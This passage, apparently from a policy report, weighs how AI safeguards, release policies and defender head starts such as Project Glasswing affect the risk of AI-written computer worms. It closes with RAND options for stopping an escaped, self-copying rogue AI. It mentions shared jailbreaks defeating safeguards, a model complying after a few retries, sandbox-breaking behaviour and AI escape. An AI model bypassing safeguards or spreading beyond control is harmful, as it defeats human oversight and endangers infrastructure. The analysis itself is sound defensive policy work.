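| Refusals | Can deny the attacker help | Can deny help with the next fraud | Can deny help with a new version |
| Account checks | Deter people who want to stay anonymous | Help police find the fraudster | Help police find the author |
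| Monitoring | Can reveal preparations | Can reveal a fraud in progress | Can show defenders how the worm works |
| Rate limits | Slow the attacker's work | Limit the number of victims | No effect |
| Account ban | Stops a known suspect | Stops further fraud from that account | No effect, unless the worm uses the account |
| Withdrawal of the model | Stops everyone who depends on it | Stops all fraud that depends on it | No effect, unless the worm uses the hosted model |

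If a fraudster deceives ten people a day, a ban on day 10 instead of day 30 spares 200 people. But a ban on either day comes too late to prevent the release of a worm if the attacker gets help with it on day 1 and releases it on day 9.

The main exception is a worm that relies on a hosted model, because the company that hosts the model can cut off every copy of the worm at once. The Toronto worm ran on an open-weight model, so it couldn't be stopped this way.

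Safeguards that let a few requests through also work less well against worms than against fraud. Suppose 100 criminals ask a model for help, and its safeguards stop each of them 99 percent of the time. If each would steal $100,000 by fraud, the safeguards cut expected losses from $10 million to $100,000. If instead each would release a worm, and the first worm does $10 billion in damage while later ones add nothing, expected damage falls only to $6.3 billion, because the chance that at least one criminal gets through is 63 percent. With ten criminals, that chance would be about 10 percent. These figures assume that each criminal succeeds or fails independently. If the criminals shared a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards), all of them could get through.

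Rate limits can delay a worm only while the model often fails to write working exploits. Halstead and Righetti report that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. If it made 400 attempts, a limit of 20 a day would delay the first success by ten days on average. Claude Mythos wrote working exploits for the same flaws 181 times, so a similar limit would delay its users much less.

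Stricter safeguards also hinder legitimate work, because a security tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that the company says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. If that is right, the previous model blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic also lets security professionals apply to use its models without some of the safeguards, which makes account checks more important.

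### Three release policies compared

Halstead and Righetti asked the first wave of their survey respondents to compare three policies for a model that had reached their exploit threshold:

- **Open weights.** Anyone can download the model, and it has no safeguards.
- **A proprietary model with safeguards.** Users can reach the model only through the company's interface, and it refuses to find flaws or write exploits. Five testers cannot find a jailbreak that works across many topics in a week, but ten testers can find one in two months.
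- **A head start for defenders.** For four months, the public gets the model with safeguards, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security testers get it without them. The company then publishes the weights.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage would be less likely under either of the last two policies than under open weights. But respondents disagreed widely about the size of the effect, and some expected it to be small.

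A policy with only a small effect would leave most of the added risk in place. Assuming open weights and no safeguards, the median expert gave a 41 percent chance of at least one such worm in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 15 percent. The new ability had roughly tripled their estimates, so a policy would have to cut the risk by about 70 percent to cancel the increase.

Respondents thought the safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. More skilled ones could get past them, or steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits to others. Monitoring might reveal suspicious patterns, but attackers would still be hard to tell from researchers.

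Safeguards that stop only lone hackers could still prevent much of the added risk, because in Halstead and Righetti's damage model this group is the most willing to release a worm but lacks the ability to do so. Skilled criminals might sell exploits, however, and this is a more serious problem because one theft could give many lone hackers the ability that the safeguards were supposed to deny them.

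The policy of proprietary models also assumed that no open-weight model would be meaningfully better than the best ones available in August 2024, which is no longer true. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on a set of short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The survey therefore probably overstates what safeguards can achieve when other developers publish the weights of comparable models.

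Several respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be enough for defenders, who have to protect many systems and decide which of many flaws to fix first. Other figures in Halstead and Righetti's report support this. Software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the critical flaws that Google's Project Zero team disclosed in 2021. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 percent of users of common software install a patch within two weeks to three months. At those rates, patching 90 percent of machines would take about 67 to 142 days from when defenders found a flaw. Even at the faster rate, a flaw found in the third month would still be open on more than 10 percent of machines when the head start ended, after about 120 days.

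However, defenders only have to patch enough machines to keep the reproduction number (R) below 1. A four-month head start could therefore be long enough for the flaws they find early. Some respondents objected that publishing the weights afterwards would cancel the benefit, since attackers could keep using the model to develop new attacks.

Biological risks have an extra checkpoint because companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their customers and orders. Computer worms lack this checkpoint because making one doesn't require ordering materials. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked experts about AI that would enable 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to synthesize influenza. They thought that combining this screening with a requirement that models be proprietary and have safeguards would bring the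 risk of a human-caused epidemic back close to its original level.

### What open weights offer defenders

AISI notes that open-weight models are useful because organizations can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company could still use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own systems.

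Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Low prices help attackers as much as they help defenders with small budgets.

Openness also has a good record in computer security. Defenders often publish tools that attackers could use, so that everyone can test their systems. Secrecy can leave people exposed, as it did when the US National Security Agency kept secret for at least five years the tools later used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Microsoft criticized the agency for not disclosing the flaws they exploited sooner.

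By convention, researchers who find a software flaw tell the software maker first and publish a few months later, when users have had time to install a patch. Once everyone has installed it, the published flaw is harmless. The comparison with publishing a model is limited because the model can go on finding new flaws.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that developers cannot recall open-weight models once released, and that users can bypass their safeguards. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

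A company can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it suspended Claude Fable for all users after a US export-control directive. The suspension also shows why some defenders prefer open weights, since any organization that relied on Fable for its security lost it through no fault of its own.

Keeping a model's weights private protects better against AI systems that copy themselves than against AI-written exploits. To build a worm that carries its own model, an attacker can use an open-weight model but would have to steal the weights of a hosted one. A hosted model can still write an exploit for an ordinary worm, and withdrawing the model later would not affect that worm.

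### How far ahead should a threshold look?

Halstead and Righetti argue that developers setting thresholds for misuse should consider only the effects in the first 6 to 12 months after a model's release. Their main reason is that open-weight models appeared to be about six months behind the leading ones. Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, attackers can switch to it, so safeguards on the original model no longer prevent much harm.

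Their second reason is that regulations often apply only to models trained with more than a set limit of computing power. Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability two- to sixfold each year, so unregulated models may soon catch up. This reason is weaker, at least for models well above the limit, because at those rates the computing power needed to match a model trained with ten times the limit would take between about 15 months and more than three years to fall below it.

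The main argument works for bounded harms. If an equivalent model will be freely available in six months, a developer that withholds its own prevents about six months of extra fraud. But if a harm lasts, the six-month limit should apply to when the harm starts, not when people suffer it.

Suppose open access to a model creates a 10 percent chance each year that someone releases a replicator that nobody can remove. The replicator would do $1 billion in damage a year for ten years. Six months of extra access adds about a 5 percent chance of $10 billion in damage, or $500 million in expected losses. An analyst who counted only the damage in the first year after the model's release would estimate the expected losses at $50 million at most.

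This makes little difference for the worms that Halstead and Righetti studied, because most of the damage comes soon after release. It could make a large difference for a contagious pathogen, or for a replicator that survives on household devices with no one to remove it.

An estimate that covers a short period can also leave out benefits. Halstead and Righetti expect better AI to increase the risk of worms at first, while users are slow to install patches. They expect defenders to start benefiting after 6 to 12 months, as AI-tested software replaces older software. An estimate covering only the first six months would include the most dangerous period but almost none of this improvement.

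The argument also assumes that somebody else will publish an equally capable model. A company deciding whether to publish the most capable open weights so far can't use the argument to justify publishing them, because its own release would end the delay that protects defenders.

### The head start with Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Unlike the head start in the survey, Glasswing did not end with Anthropic publishing the weights. The company later released Fable, a version of Mythos with strong cyber safeguards.

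Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, said that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic had also used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Independent security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated serious and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious.

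By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Many reports were recent, and some patches may have gone uncounted because maintainers did not announce them. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The gap between findings and fixes later widened. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

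These numbers probably understate what Glasswing achieved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the programme. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes a flaw in its own software, the fix does not appear in the public record. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Companies that control their own code thus seem able to act faster than volunteers who maintain open-source code.

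A count of fixes is also a poor measure of protection against worms, because most flaws would never enable a large one. Each fix removes some opportunities for ordinary break-ins. But if 100 flaws could each let a worm spread through most of the world's computers, fixing 99 of them would not slow a worm that used the last one. The public figures do not show whether Glasswing fixed the few flaws that matter most for worms.

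Publishing a patch can increase the danger for people who don't install it. Halstead and Righetti report that Mythos produced test exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch becoming available. Users may take weeks to install the same patch, though faster installation is possible. During attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in 2021, owners patched 80 percent of the servers within ten days.

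In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people time but cures nothing. They note that hospitals, utilities and ports often lack the staff to use a model to improve their security, and recommend government-backed programmes to build tools for them and send engineers to help. They also say that restricting access delays useful products, makes a developer's claims harder to check and favours organizations that already have resources.

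Anthropic has responded to some of these problems. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting patches installed. In October, Anthropic gave more vetted security teams access to models with fewer safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

The head start was also shorter than it looked. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* reports that within weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos on cybersecurity tests. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind leading hosted models. If that gap had applied to Mythos, an equivalent open-weight model would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight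 models would repeat such a large jump in ability.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models has made it pointless to debate restricting Mythos. This is a good objection to restrictions meant to last for years, but a weaker one to a short delay, because patches that owners install during the delay can lower a worm's R after the restrictions end. A delay helps much less, however, if maintainers cannot fix the flaws they already know about.

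### After an escape

Defenders can still reduce R after a worm has escaped by patching machines that are not yet infected, blocking the worm's traffic and disinfecting the machines it has reached. A combination of these measures can stop a worm even when each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose R is 3. Patching half of the vulnerable machines lowers R to 1.5, so the worm still spreads. Halving the time that machines stay infected has the same effect. Doing both lowers R to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. Patching would help less against an adaptive worm like the one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, so defenders would have to rely more on the other measures.

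Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, considers what the US government could do if ordinary measures failed. It assumes that an AI system has spread, or soon will spread, around the world and threatens human survival or the continued functioning of the US government. Vermeer examined three drastic options that the US might be able to carry out alone:

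| Option | Intended effect | Why it might fail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI needs | Buildings and surge protection may shield them | Damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies can't spread or coordinate | The network has many alternative routes | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and infrastructure |
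| AI tools that hunt the AI or compete with it | The tools delete copies or take over computing resources | Nobody knows whether they would work against a sophisticated AI | The tools could also escape control |

Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 nuclear explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong electromagnetic pulse. Other countries could mistake the explosions for a first strike. The pulses might also harm people's ability to respond more than they harmed the AI, especially if the AI had protected equipment or backups.

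Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and Vermeer counts over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but a capable AI might find other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove the remaining copies without using the internet to coordinate.

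One proposed AI tool would copy itself onto computers and compete with the rogue AI for those computers' resources. The government would then be releasing a second self-propagating program to stop the first, and the second program's reproduction number (R) would also be uncertain.

Vermeer concludes that the available tools are unlikely to work reliably, and that governments should plan their response in advance and focus on preventing such an escape. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or separating networks. These would make more sense against a worm or replicator that did not threaten human survival, but someone would first have to find where it was running.

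Governments would also need to find out who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US officials identified this as a key need in shaping the international response. A government that mistook an escaped AI for a foreign attack could retaliate against a country whose help it needed to remove the AI's copies.
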